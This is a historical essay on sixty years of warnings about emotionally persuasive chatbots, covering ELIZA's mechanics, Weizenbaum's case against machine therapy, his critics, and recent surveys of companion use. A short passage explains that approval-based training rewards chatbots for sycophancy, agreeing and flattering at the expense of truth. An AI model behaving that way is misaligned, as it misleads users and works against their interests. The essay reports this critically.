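# Sixty years of warnings about emotionally persuasive conversational machines, and how they turned out

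## The machines that the warnings were about

A conversational machine is a program or robot that exchanges language with a person. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the first famous one, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. People typed to it and it replied in text. Some confided in it, which troubled Weizenbaum, and he later argued that machines should never do certain kinds of human work. Other critics have since warned that talking machines that seem to care will deceive people, replace human contact and give companies a way to exploit trust. The critics have had opponents from the start, including people who expected such machines to help patients nobody else was helping.

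For most of those sixty years, there was little evidence to test the warnings against, because few people had a machine worth talking to for long. Many people now do, but the machines have also changed, and a warning about one does not automatically apply to the next. This section starts with ELIZA, partly because it is simple enough to explain completely.

### How ELIZA worked

A user of ELIZA sat at a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, typed a sentence and pressed the carriage return twice. The program then cut the sentence up and built a reply from the pieces. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) deliberately explained the procedure in detail because, he wrote, once a reader sees how such a program works, "its magic crumbles away".

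The program first scanned the sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a list of keywords. Some keywords ranked above others, and a higher-ranked keyword replaced a lower-ranked one found earlier. Once the program had a keyword, it discarded everything after the next comma or full stop, so it worked on only a single phrase or sentence.

Each keyword came with decomposition rules, templates for splitting a sentence into numbered parts. In Weizenbaum's example, "It seems that you hate me", the word "you" brings up the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. The template splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".

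Each template had its own reassembly rules for building a reply from the parts. The rule in this case was (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program dropped the first part, put the third part in place of the 3, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". The rule didn't depend on the meaning of "hate", so it would also have turned "It seems that you floop me" into "What makes you think I floop you".

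If a template did not fit, the program tried the next one. "It seems that you hate" has no "me" in it, so the template above fails, and the program works down to (0 YOU 0), which fits any phrase containing "you". If the program found no keyword at all, it printed a remark with no content or brought back something from earlier. The second trick could be very effective, as in the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published. The user complains about a boyfriend and a father, then types the single word "Bullies". The program found no keyword in this, so it fell back on a stored phrase and printed a question about whether this had to do with the boyfriend, who had come up many lines before. The reply reads like a therapist making a connection.

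ELIZA was a general program that took its keywords and rules from a separate script, which anyone could swap for another. The famous therapist was a script named DOCTOR. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) point out that later copies of the program blurred the distinction between ELIZA and DOCTOR. Their research began when they found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021. They document at least five major versions of ELIZA, as well as other scripts, including one for teaching mathematics.

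Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because he needed a kind of conversation in which ignorance would not show. His script imitated the followers of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who tend to turn a patient's statements into questions. A psychiatrist is free, in Weizenbaum's words, "to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, and that it keeps up the speaker's sense of "being heard and understood" whether or not the assumption is true.

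### The ELIZA effect

The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of how it talks is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum described it in 1966, before it had that name. He wrote that people defend their impression that the machine understands them by attributing to it background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability that it does not have. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

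*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) describes a two-page article from 1962 in which Weizenbaum had already proposed, with some sarcasm, a score for the author of an "artificially intelligent" program. You take the percentage of observers who are fooled and multiply it by how long they take to catch on. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret machines and never meant to build a chatbot. The full title of the 1966 paper and an unpublished outline of experiments that Weizenbaum signed both support this. But Weizenbaum never ran those experiments, and years later he gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a simpler explanation, that he had been looking for a setting in which he could keep up an illusion of mutual understanding. Both accounts may be true of him at different times.

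The term "ELIZA effect" covers two different reactions. Someone may believe that a person is typing at the other end, or may know it is a program and feel listened to anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who did much to popularise the term, observed in the 1980s that many ELIZA users avoided questions that would make it talk nonsense. They were protecting the illusion, which suggests that it had not simply fooled them. Shrager adds that neither reaction is abnormal. People infer the meaning behind other people's words all day, usually correctly, and they do the same with a machine's words.

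Anthropomorphism is the wider habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. It does not require language, as when people name their cars. A social robot is a physical machine, such as a toy or robot pet, designed for people to treat as a creature or partner. It can evoke anthropomorphism without saying anything intelligible.

### What came after ELIZA

Both kinds of machine drew warnings. The table gives the main ones, with the year in which each appeared or went on sale.

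| Machine | Year | How it held a person's attention |
|---|---|---|
| PARRY | 1972 | Answered like a paranoid patient, so that its evasions and odd replies seemed in character |
| A.L.I.C.E. | 1995 | Had a far larger stock of patterns than ELIZA and so could chat about more things |
| Tamagotchi | 1996 | A pocket-sized electronic pet that beeped for food and care, and "died" without them |
| Furby | 1998 | A furry toy that babbled in its own language and used more English as time passed |
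| AIBO | 1999 | A robot dog that behaved differently depending on how its owner treated it |
| Paro | 2005 | A robot baby seal that moved and cried when someone stroked it, used mostly with old people |
| Voice assistants (Siri, Alexa) | 2011, 2014 | Answered spoken requests in a human-sounding voice |
| Xiaoice | 2014 | Microsoft's chatbot for China, which it built for long, sympathetic conversation |
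| Replika | 2017 | Let each user create and name a partner of their own |
| Character.AI | 2022 | Offered any number of invented characters, many of them written by other users |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | Gave a usable answer to almost anything, including personal troubles |

The toys and robot pets worked by needing something from their owners or responding to touch. The programs worked by holding a conversation, and the intended length varies widely. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) puts voice assistants at one to three exchanges per session and customer-service bots at three to seven. It sets no limit for "virtual companions", a group in which it includes ELIZA, Xiaoice, Replika and ChatGPT. In the narrower sense that matters for the warnings, a companion chatbot is one that someone builds or uses for a continuing personal relationship. Replika fit that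 definition from the beginning, but ELIZA hardly did, since each conversation started from nothing.

### What large language models changed

Brinkman and Grudin also describe Microsoft's Zo, a companion from just before the present generation. Zo, a North American counterpart to Xiaoice, ran from 2016 to 2019 and talked with more than a million people. Its engineers had collected over 80 million pairs of remarks and responses from public discussion forums. When a user typed something, the software searched for similar remarks, ranked them and sent back the response paired with the best match. Other components caught forbidden topics or gave fixed answers to common questions such as "how old are you?" Zo kept almost nothing of the conversation beyond a few keywords, and might say it loved a musician and later say it hated the same one. Even so, some conversations ran to hundreds of turns,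 and some users insisted that hidden humans must be writing the replies.

Zo drew its responses from a store of things people had already said. Present chatbots are based on large language models, which compose each reply afresh. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, piece by piece. A model takes the conversation so far into account when it answers, so the reply can be about the user's own mother or job. Shrager thought the difference was smaller than it looks, and wrote in April 2024 that such models follow a change of direction about as poorly as ELIZA did. The chatbots of 2026, however, can follow a long conversation through many changes of subject.

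Chatbots used to carry nothing over from one session to the next. In 2024 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory for facts about the user, and a year later it extended this to past conversations more generally. The surrounding software saves notes or looks up old passages and adds them to the text the model receives, while the model itself stays the same between chats. To the user, though, it looks like an acquaintance who remembers the name of the dog. Voice features have also changed. Earlier assistants turned speech into text and read out a written answer, while some newer models take in and produce sound directly, so they can respond to the user's tone of voice and speak with a tone of their own.

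Training on human approval is the change that bears most directly on the warnings. After the first round of training, developers show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program to score replies, giving higher scores to those people are likely to prefer. They then adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly. Weizenbaum wrote his rules by hand and guessed at what would keep people talking, whereas this method uses people's preferences to shape the replies directly. Much of the helpfulness of present chatbots comes from this step, but it also rewards them for pleasing people. That is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree and flatter at the expense of the truth or the user's interest.

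This makes the ELIZA effect harder to diagnose. One could print out ELIZA's script and show that the program had no understanding or feelings. Someone who believes that a chatbot has followed a complicated story about a family quarrel may now be right. They would have much less reason to believe that it is fond of them, which is the belief that most of the warnings concern.

### How many people use chatbots for company

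Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots at all vary. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of adults surveyed in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week. The Pew Research Center's figure is 49%, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). The figure for a single week should be the lower of the two, so the surveys must differ in their samples or wording. Together they only narrow the share to somewhere between half and two thirds.

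The most useful source on the use of chatbots for company and emotional support is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months. The figure is broad because it counts anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which two thirds of the group reported. Only 20% of the group (about 5% of adults online) had turned to a chatbot when lonely, while 32% (about 9% of adults online) had discussed their feelings with one and 9% (between 2% and 3% of adults online) had used one for romantic chat.

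Here too, the answers depended on the wording of the question. When the center asked its companion users whether they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", 38% agreed, nearly twice as many as had ticked the box for loneliness. A fair estimate is that between one in twenty and one in ten American adults online use a chatbot for company, which is already more than ten million people.

Few of them seem to rely on a product made for the purpose. In the full tables, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 54% of the group named ChatGPT as the chatbot they use most and 1% named Character.AI. Two thirds mostly type and 12% mostly talk. They are fairly young. In the United States, 38% of online adults aged 30 to 49 belong to the group, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over.

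The share may be even higher among young people. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world found that 33% had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship. The 33% figure is very high and, like Elon's 27%, probably depends on a broad definition of "companion".

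There is now enough experience to check sixty years of warnings against what happened. Which of the harms that the critics named came about, and for whom? Which of the safeguards they asked for did nobody adopt? How many of the warnings were forecasts, meaning precise enough for someone to mark them right or wrong? And what can people who predict harm from AI today learn from how the warnings turned out?

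## Weizenbaum's case: some human work should not be given to machines

In 1966 Weizenbaum worried about misplaced trust in computers but raised no objection to machine therapists. By 1976 he thought that handing therapy to a machine would be wrong even if the patients' symptoms went away, and this position made him famous as a critic of computing. He came to defend three claims that readers often treat as one: people readily credit a program with understanding it lacks, patients who get therapy from a machine will learn to see themselves as objects, and some work belongs to people, however well a machine might do it. Evidence could settle the first claim and might help assess the second, but it can't settle the third, which is a moral claim.

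### From a technical worry to a moral one

The warning in the 1966 paper takes up a few lines near the end. Weizenbaum observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. Anyone interpreting "What the machine says" had to decide how far to believe it, much like someone typing to ELIZA. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". He added that "a certain danger lurks there" and then returned to technical matters.

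Weizenbaum worried about a mistaken inference. We usually trust the judgement of someone who has understood our situation, so we may give the same trust to a program that seems to understand, even though it hasn't earned it. An official reading a printout is just as open to this mistake, which doesn't depend on loneliness or affection.

His remedy at the time was technical too. ELIZA kept a conversation going by hiding what it had failed to understand, and he wanted later programs to reveal it. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) includes a session with a new version that did. The user gives it formulas for the areas of a circle, a sphere and a square, then the radius of a ball, and asks for the area of the ball. The program has no information about what a ball is, so it asks the user to confirm its assumption that a ball is a circle. When the user types "no", it tries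 a sphere. Weizenbaum granted that people also sometimes hide their misunderstandings, perhaps out of politeness, but he did not want a machine to do it as a general strategy.

Weizenbaum was almost indifferent to therapy in the same paper. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, though the work might conceivably lead to something useful there. He knew that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted to use conversational programs with real patients, and commented only that unsolved technical problems would delay this for a very long time. He even imagined a set of hospital scripts in which one would interview incoming patients and pass them on to another that played the specialist.

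Five years later, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) argued that the side effects of a new technology matter more than its direct effects. His example was the microscope, which let people see microorganisms and so helped end the belief that God sent disease as a punishment. He feared that the computer would change people's self-image just as deeply, by persuading them that the brain is "merely a meat machine", a phrase he took from a colleague.

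He thought this was already happening around the huge computer systems that governments and armed forces relied on, which no single person understood any longer. Nobody was responsible for "what the machine says", he wrote, repeating his phrase from 1966, and men who depended on such machines every day began to believe that people were machines too. He thought most of the potential harm came from the properties people attribute to computers, rather than from what computers can do. He concluded that computer scientists had a duty to make modest claims and to turn down some kinds of work. He called it "thoroughly immoral" to plead that someone else would do the work anyway.

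In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he had not realised that very short exposures to a fairly simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). He now opposed machine therapy outright. *If software is narrative* (Natale, 2018) quotes him asking whether we wish to encourage people to live on the basis of "patent fraud, charlatanism, and unreality".

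### The reply to McCarthy

Weizenbaum put the argument most plainly when defending it against John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy had reviewed the book harshly and saw no good objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied that April in *A Response to John McCarthy*. Of the five main points McCarthy had listed from the book, Weizenbaum accepted without complaint only the point that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do.

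The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both thought that a computer shouldn't do a task that nobody should do, and that psychotherapy was sometimes worth practising. They disagreed about work that is good when a person does it but, according to Weizenbaum, bad when a machine does.

Weizenbaum began with lobotomy, an operation in which surgeons cut connections in the front of the brain. He wrote that it "cures" certain mental disorders, but asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. Lobotomy calmed some very disturbed people and left many of them dull and passive. Someone who counted only the original symptoms could call that a success. McCarthy's condition, "if it cures people", has the same weakness, because it depends on what counts as a cure.

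Weizenbaum again used surgeons to explain how a conversation with a program could do comparable damage. He thought that after years of seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, many surgeons come to see everybody that way, including themselves. He accepted that a surgeon needs some distance to cut into living flesh, but he thought nothing should ever encourage the patient to feel like a mere object. He feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". He also thought it would spread an idea of what a human being is that would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

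This argument has a gap, because the story about surgeons concerns the person holding the knife, and in machine therapy no person does the treating. The harm to the patient must come about in some other way. The 1972 essay suggests how this might happen. A patient whom a program seems to understand may conclude that a program could grasp everything in a person. That would also remove an awkwardness in Weizenbaum's position, since people who feel deeply understood do not seem to feel like objects. On this reading, they overrate the machine and, as a result, underrate people.

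Weizenbaum wanted to keep machines out of some work because he believed that a computer learns about the world differently from a human being, and that its intelligence must therefore always remain alien to "a certain range of human affairs". His argument did not assume that computers would have limited intelligence. He quoted to McCarthy a passage from his own book in which he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. In 1972 he had thought that doctors and chemists might be conversing with computers in natural language by the end of the decade.

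A cleverer machine would still be alien in this sense, so recent progress does not refute Weizenbaum, though it does make his position harder to apply. Today's chatbots have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's accounts of their parents, marriages and grief. That is closer to a human upbringing than anything the machines he knew had. He would probably have replied that reading about mothers is different from having one. In the 1967 paper he had said that any two people have some basis for understanding each other because they share experiences such as being born of a mother.

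### Predictions and moral claims

Weizenbaum's warning about deception could have turned out to be wrong, because it can be tested by having enough people talk to a program and seeing whether they overrate it. In 1966 he wrote down some of the right questions, including what people come to believe about a machine when they know from the start that it is one. Shrager found that Weizenbaum planned experiments of this kind but never ran them.

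His fear about patients is also a prediction, which researchers could partly test by asking people how they see themselves before and after machine therapy and comparing them with the patients of human therapists. But Weizenbaum named no measure or date, and he wrote "necessarily", so if the patients reported no change, he could still say that they had absorbed the diminished picture of themselves without noticing. Harm to "human culture" is even harder to check, because many other things change a culture at the same time.

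The claim that some work is wrong to hand over to machines, whatever the results, is moral rather than empirical. No trial could refute it, or the view that it is wrong to read other people's letters even if they never find out. The claim still needs reasons, although being untestable is not a defect in a moral claim.

The lobotomy comparison is a weaker reason than it seems. Doctors gave up lobotomy largely because the damage became clear and drugs offered an alternative. The first measures had missed that damage, so the comparison supports looking harder for harm, but it does not show that a treatment can be wrong when it does no harm.

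Weizenbaum had two better reasons. He thought that a program posing as a therapist defrauds the patient. He also held that treating people as less than whole persons always dehumanises them, and he told McCarthy that this was "simply a statement of fact". If so, machine therapy is dehumanising by definition for as long as machines cannot relate to a whole person.

The argument assumes that a machine regards its user in some way, which is doubtful. A self-help book has no view of its reader, and few people would call it dehumanising. Weizenbaum could answer that a book doesn't appear to listen. But that is again an objection to pretence, and much of it wouldn't apply to a program that was frank about its limits, like his own program of 1967. These points don't answer his belief that a suffering person is owed the attention of another person, which many people share. That belief supports providing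 human therapists, but it doesn't settle what to offer someone who can't get one.

### How thin the evidence was

Weizenbaum offered very little evidence that ELIZA deceived people. He wrote in 1966 that "some subjects" were hard to convince that it was not human, but he did not report how many there were or who they were. His 1967 paper shows that he told users to imagine a problem of the sort one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend that they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. These instructions make the 1966 subjects harder to interpret, because some of the people who behaved as if ELIZA were a psychiatrist were doing what Weizenbaum had asked.

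The most famous evidence is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, which he first told in the same paper. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to try it. She typed a few sentences while he watched, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

Weizenbaum took her wish to be alone as proof of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. But he also wrote that "of course" she knew she was talking to a machine. People can want privacy for what they are writing even when they know a machine will process it, and few would want an employer reading over their shoulder. He did not report what she typed or why she wanted to be alone.

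The story became more dramatic as others repeated it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, Weizenbaum's secretary "insisted" that he leave. Later writers have also confused her with the "young lady" whose conversation about her boyfriend and father Weizenbaum printed as a sample. The historians Berry and Ciston say the two may have been different people and ask whether either existed. Weizenbaum enjoyed fooling people and then revealing the trick, and Berry and Ciston consider that the women might be composites, or even a running joke at MIT.

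They had some grounds for suspicion. A copy of the sample conversation in the MIT archives, dated 22 March 1965, differs from the version printed in 1966. In the archive copy, the user hopes to get along with her father and doesn't mention her mother. In the printed version, she hopes to get along with her mother and has an extra line about needing help. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.

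The doubt about the secretary has since shrunk. Someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told the researchers that his secretary had introduced them to ELIZA on a visit to MIT. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they now believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty". So she probably existed and probably used the program, but Weizenbaum is still the only source for what happened on the day he described.

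Natale's account helps explain why such a slight story spread so widely. Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA to teach people that machine intelligence is an illusion, and the secretary anecdote made that point in a few sentences that anyone could repeat. Many people drew the opposite lesson after the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its talking computer HAL, and took ELIZA for something close to a machine that understood language. Both stories spread much further than the program's abilities justified. Natale also mentions a computer salesman who lost his temper with ELIZA, not knowing that he was typing to a program. He was much more clearly deceived than the secretary, but he showed no sign of emotional attachment.

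The best support for Weizenbaum comes from psychiatrists, who get less attention. In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, he described psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use. If his account is right, trained professionals saw great promise for patients in a program that understood nothing, which is close to what he had warned of in 1966. A little testimony also comes from others. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, quoted by Shrager, worked with ELIZA in the 1960s and found that its plausible conversation often led to disputes over how intelligent the computer was.

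It is reasonable to believe that many people overrated ELIZA, but there is weaker support for Weizenbaum's claim of "powerful delusional thinking". The closest evidence is that some people were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Weizenbaum did not say how many there were or how long they stayed unconvinced.

### What the recovered code changed

*Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, July 2026) came out of a five-year study of the original code and the papers around it. The eight-author book describes a far more sophisticated system than the one in the textbooks. A related article, *Conversations about conversational code* (Marino, Weil and colleagues, 2026), reports undocumented features and other discrepancies between the program and Weizenbaum's published accounts of it. Some are small, such as the 1966 paper describing ELIZA as splitting sentences at commas and full stops when the code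 also splits them at the word "but".

The discovery most relevant to his argument is that the program had many other uses. According to Berry and colleagues, versions from 1967 onwards could run several scripts at once, and teachers at MIT and Harvard used them in computer-assisted education. Other scripts served psychiatric research, dealt with poems about the concentration camp at Belsen and parodied Richard Nixon. Weizenbaum was enthusiastic about the program's use in teaching. His 1967 paper includes a colleague's tutorial on synchronising a clock in New York with one in San Francisco, in which the program questions the student's assumptions step by step.

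He therefore had no objection to conversational machines in general, and was happy to let one teach physics. But a pupil can also feel understood by a machine that understands nothing, and he does not explain in his reply to McCarthy why this should matter so much more for a patient. The most likely reason is that in therapy the relationship is part of the treatment, whereas the physics is right or wrong whoever explains it.

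The recovered code also somewhat weakens Weizenbaum's rhetoric in 1976, which relied on the contrast between a "relatively simple" program and its powerful effects. Some contrast remains, since even the fuller ELIZA worked by matching patterns. Code can't show what users believed, but transcripts are better evidence, and Shrager reports that researchers have found some from the Massachusetts General experiments among the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. The code for the later versions, which students used, is still missing.

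### What the users wanted

Weizenbaum wrote far more about what ELIZA did to people than about what they got out of it. In 1966 he noted that the sense of being heard has "a crucial psychological utility" for the speaker, and that it may be an illusion in conversations between people as well. Ten years later he treated the same feeling as a symptom. Natale notes that Turkle reads the secretary story differently, as a possible sign that users keep up the illusion because they want to bring a machine to life. If she is right, the secretary was a willing participant and was not deceived.

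People may also have had practical reasons to prefer a machine. The introduction to McCorduck's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* cites research in which people disclosed more about their health to computers than to doctors because they did not feel judged. Others had little access to a therapist. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, Colby knew this from working in a big state mental hospital, where many patients could not expect even one session a month. When Weizenbaum asked whether it really helps people to prefer a machine therapist to a human one, he assumed that they could choose.

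Weizenbaum answered satisfied users by comparing their belief that ELIZA understood them to the belief that fortune-tellers have deep insight. A fortune-teller's happy customers are no evidence that the fortune-teller can see the future. This is a fair reply to people who say the program understood them, but a weaker one to people who say it made them feel better, because they are in a good position to know. Weizenbaum could still say, as he did about lobotomy, that something can bring relief and do too much harm to be justified. But then he needed evidence of harm beyond the fact that people had liked talking to the program.

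The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recalls that shortly after ChatGPT gained a voice in 2023, OpenAI's head of safety described having "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with it. She knew as well as anyone what she was talking to. Weizenbaum would presumably have said she shared the delusion he saw in ELIZA's users, but it is at least as likely that she found the conversation worth having and had no illusions about the machine. He barely allowed for that possibility in his account of ELIZA's users.

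## The case for machine help: Colby, McCarthy and later defenders

Those who rejected Weizenbaum's warnings mostly argued from the needs of patients who had nobody to talk to. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who wanted to use conversational programs in hospitals, saw little point in comparing a machine with a good therapist the patient would never meet. John McCarthy asked what could be wrong with a program that cured people. Others shared some of Weizenbaum's fears but still wanted the experiments to go ahead. Defenders of today's chatbots make much the same arguments, but people now use chatbots for company as well as treatment, and the arguments apply less well to company.

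### Hundreds of patients an hour

A month after Weizenbaum published his paper on ELIZA, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, proposed a program for real patients. A patient could type anything, and the program would ask questions, rephrase what the patient had said and sometimes offer an interpretation. Colby and his colleagues expected a computer system built for the purpose to handle several hundred patients an hour.

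That figure relied on time-sharing, then fairly new, in which one large computer served many terminals by switching rapidly between them. People in a typed conversation spend most of their time reading, thinking and typing, and the computer could use that time to answer others.

Colby and colleagues wanted to keep the therapist, who would help design and run the system and "would become a much more efficient man". They said the program needed more work before clinical use, and they recommended it to hospitals short of therapists only "if the method proves beneficial". McCorduck, who worked at Stanford at the time and took Colby's side, remembers a bolder argument: a program that patients could use whenever they liked was better than one session a month, whatever its drawbacks. The 1966 version is sounder, because a bad program, like a bad therapist, can leave a patient worse off than no therapy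 would. A shortage of therapists is a good reason to test machine therapy, but it doesn't show that the therapy works.

Colby answered the charge of dehumanisation nine years before Weizenbaum's book made it famous. According to *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982), he wrote in 1967 that it was dehumanising to "herd" thousands of patients into mental hospitals, and that computers might help to undo this. Weizenbaum had in mind what a patient loses when a machine replaces an attentive human being, whereas Colby was comparing the machine with a crowded ward. Colby's comparison is the right one for deciding what to offer a particular patient next month, but it is a poorer guide to policy over decades, because a hospital that has a cheap machine may stop trying to hire therapists.

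The early programs were not good enough to settle the matter. Selmi and colleagues, citing Colby's own paper, report that almost everyone who used them felt annoyed or frustrated because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. These users don't sound much like the deluded people Weizenbaum described, nor do they sound like people getting effective treatment.

### McCarthy's question

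McCarthy's question, which Weizenbaum answered with the example of lobotomy, puts the burden of proof on the critic. Someone who objects to a drug that works has to point to a side effect, a cost or a better drug, and on McCarthy's view an opponent of machine therapy should have to do the same.

McCarthy also distrusted moral claims that nobody could check. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought that applying it to a real case would take a priesthood, and that priests soon gather wherever there is power. Weizenbaum protested that he had meant people need no experts to tell them what is right. But McCarthy's worry has some force for therapy. If machine therapy is wrong whatever its results, somebody has to refuse it to a patient who feels better for it, and it isn't obvious who has the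 authority to do that.

In his answer, Weizenbaum also wrote that he could not see how such a system could cure people at all, in a broad enough sense of "cure". That is partly a prediction about results, so Weizenbaum was conceding something to McCarthy, who wanted to argue about them.

McCarthy did not help his case by blaming the book on "new left" politics and on quarrels over jobs at MIT. McCorduck, too, suggests a personal motive, that Weizenbaum may have turned to moralising because he was making no progress with his complaint that Colby had stolen his program. She is hardly neutral, since Weizenbaum became her determined enemy. Even if she is right, a petty motive would not make his objection unsound.

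### What Lederberg and Buchanan conceded

Two of McCarthy's colleagues at Stanford, the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, reviewed the book more sympathetically. Both had worked on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists identify molecules, so they had a stake in the field Weizenbaum was attacking.

Lederberg (1976) sent McCarthy a first version of his review in March, and it didn't mention psychotherapy. Weizenbaum sent comments, and the revised version, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, adds a paragraph on the subject that is the best short statement of the defenders' case from that time. Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them found the exchange useful while "well knowing that they are at best talking to themselves". He also asked whether experiments could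 show that such therapy helped and was worth the money. The answers so far were "speculative and anecdotal", he wrote. He was sceptical himself, but he did not think that was a good enough reason to dismiss the idea. In therapy the patient has to do most of the work of understanding, and a machine might help with that work in much the same way as a book does.

He had already conceded much to Weizenbaum. In both versions he wrote that compassion and judgement draw on a lifetime of being human, "in a word, of having shared love", and that machines were neither likely to have this nor desirable if they did. Many kinds of work would therefore remain uniquely human. He also warned against trusting a complex program just because its designers were clever, since only experience could show whether it worked.

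Lederberg rejected the claim that seeing people as machines leads to treating them badly. He argued that the most savage tyrants he could find in history, including the Nazis, had no doubt that human beings possess a special vital force, but thought one people had more of it than others. This is a good reply to Weizenbaum's fear for human culture, but an incomplete one, because a belief can do harm without producing a tyranny.

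Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, criticised the argument more carefully. As Buchanan reconstructed it, Weizenbaum held that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons and that computers can never fully understand human problems, and concluded that computers should not deal with human affairs. Buchanan replied that even if computers never understand us, the conclusion depends on what it means to dehumanise someone, which he thought was much less simple than Weizenbaum made it. Sometimes we want to be treated as less than whole persons, as in an election, where each voter should be anonymous.

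Buchanan agreed that many programs had become too complex for anyone to understand, and that managers had given up some of their responsibility to technology. His remedy was a program that could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, used by someone willing to overrule it. Weizenbaum had wanted something similar in 1967. Today's chatbots only appear to meet this standard, because the explanations they give on request may not describe how they produced their replies.

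Buchanan rejected Weizenbaum's advice that scientists should refuse work when an inner voice tells them it is wrong. Nobody else can hear that voice, so knowing that a scientist has consulted it doesn't make the public any safer. Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to give up projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee. Buchanan thought this would rule out nearly all interesting research on energy, communication or transport. He preferred the mathematician Norbert Wiener's advice to give people and computers the work that suits each of them. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether therapy is work for people or for computers.

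Stanford planned to publish the three reviews together. Weizenbaum told Buchanan in a September 1976 email that Buchanan's review was deep enough to deserve a careful answer, but that he would probably not have time to write one.

### From conversation to courses of treatment

Over the next few years some researchers gave up on free conversation and built more modest programs. Selmi and colleagues wrote one called MORTON for people with mild to moderate depression. It delivered cognitive behaviour therapy, which teaches patients to notice and correct the distorted thoughts that make them miserable. Because this treatment is short and follows a manual, a computer could deliver it without understanding much of what the patient typed.

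MORTON's course took six to eight sessions over six weeks, and most of the patient's answers were multiple choice. In one exercise, a boss shouts at an employee, who thinks "I can't do anything right", and the patient chooses whether the employee will feel anxious, depressed or angry. The boss then shouts at an employee who thinks the boss has a nerve. If the patient again chooses "depressed", the program explains that this employee would be angry, and that different thoughts about the same event produce different feelings.

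Much of Weizenbaum's objection does not apply to a program like this, because a patient can learn the lesson without believing that the machine understands anyone. Some of it still applied to MORTON, which introduced itself by name, spoke in the first person and called patients by their first names to establish rapport.

Colby also worked on treating depression, and 99% Invisible mentions his later program, "Overcoming Depression". He did not give up on talk, and in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program* he quoted Socrates on curing the soul with "fair words".

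The argument from scarcity had meanwhile become more specific. In a review of the book *Hands-On Help*, Greist (2011) tells how the psychiatrist Isaac Marks spent more than twenty years trying to get enough therapists and training programmes to take up an effective treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He failed, so he and his colleagues put it on a computer. A proven treatment that patients couldn't get is a stronger argument for a machine than a general complaint about crowded hospitals. In the book, Marks and his co-authors list 97 computer therapy systems, which researchers had tested in 175 studies. Greist, who had worked on MORTON and shared the rights to two of the 97, concluded that using non-human devices "is not inhumane".

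### The same arguments about companions

Scarcity is harder to show when people use a chatbot for company, because friendship has no equivalent of a clinic's waiting list. Nearly all the young people in Gallup's survey had a strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion must have had a human alternative of some kind. The scarcity argument still applies to people who are housebound, bereaved or badly isolated, and they may gain the most. It supports helping them, but does little to justify a product for everyone.

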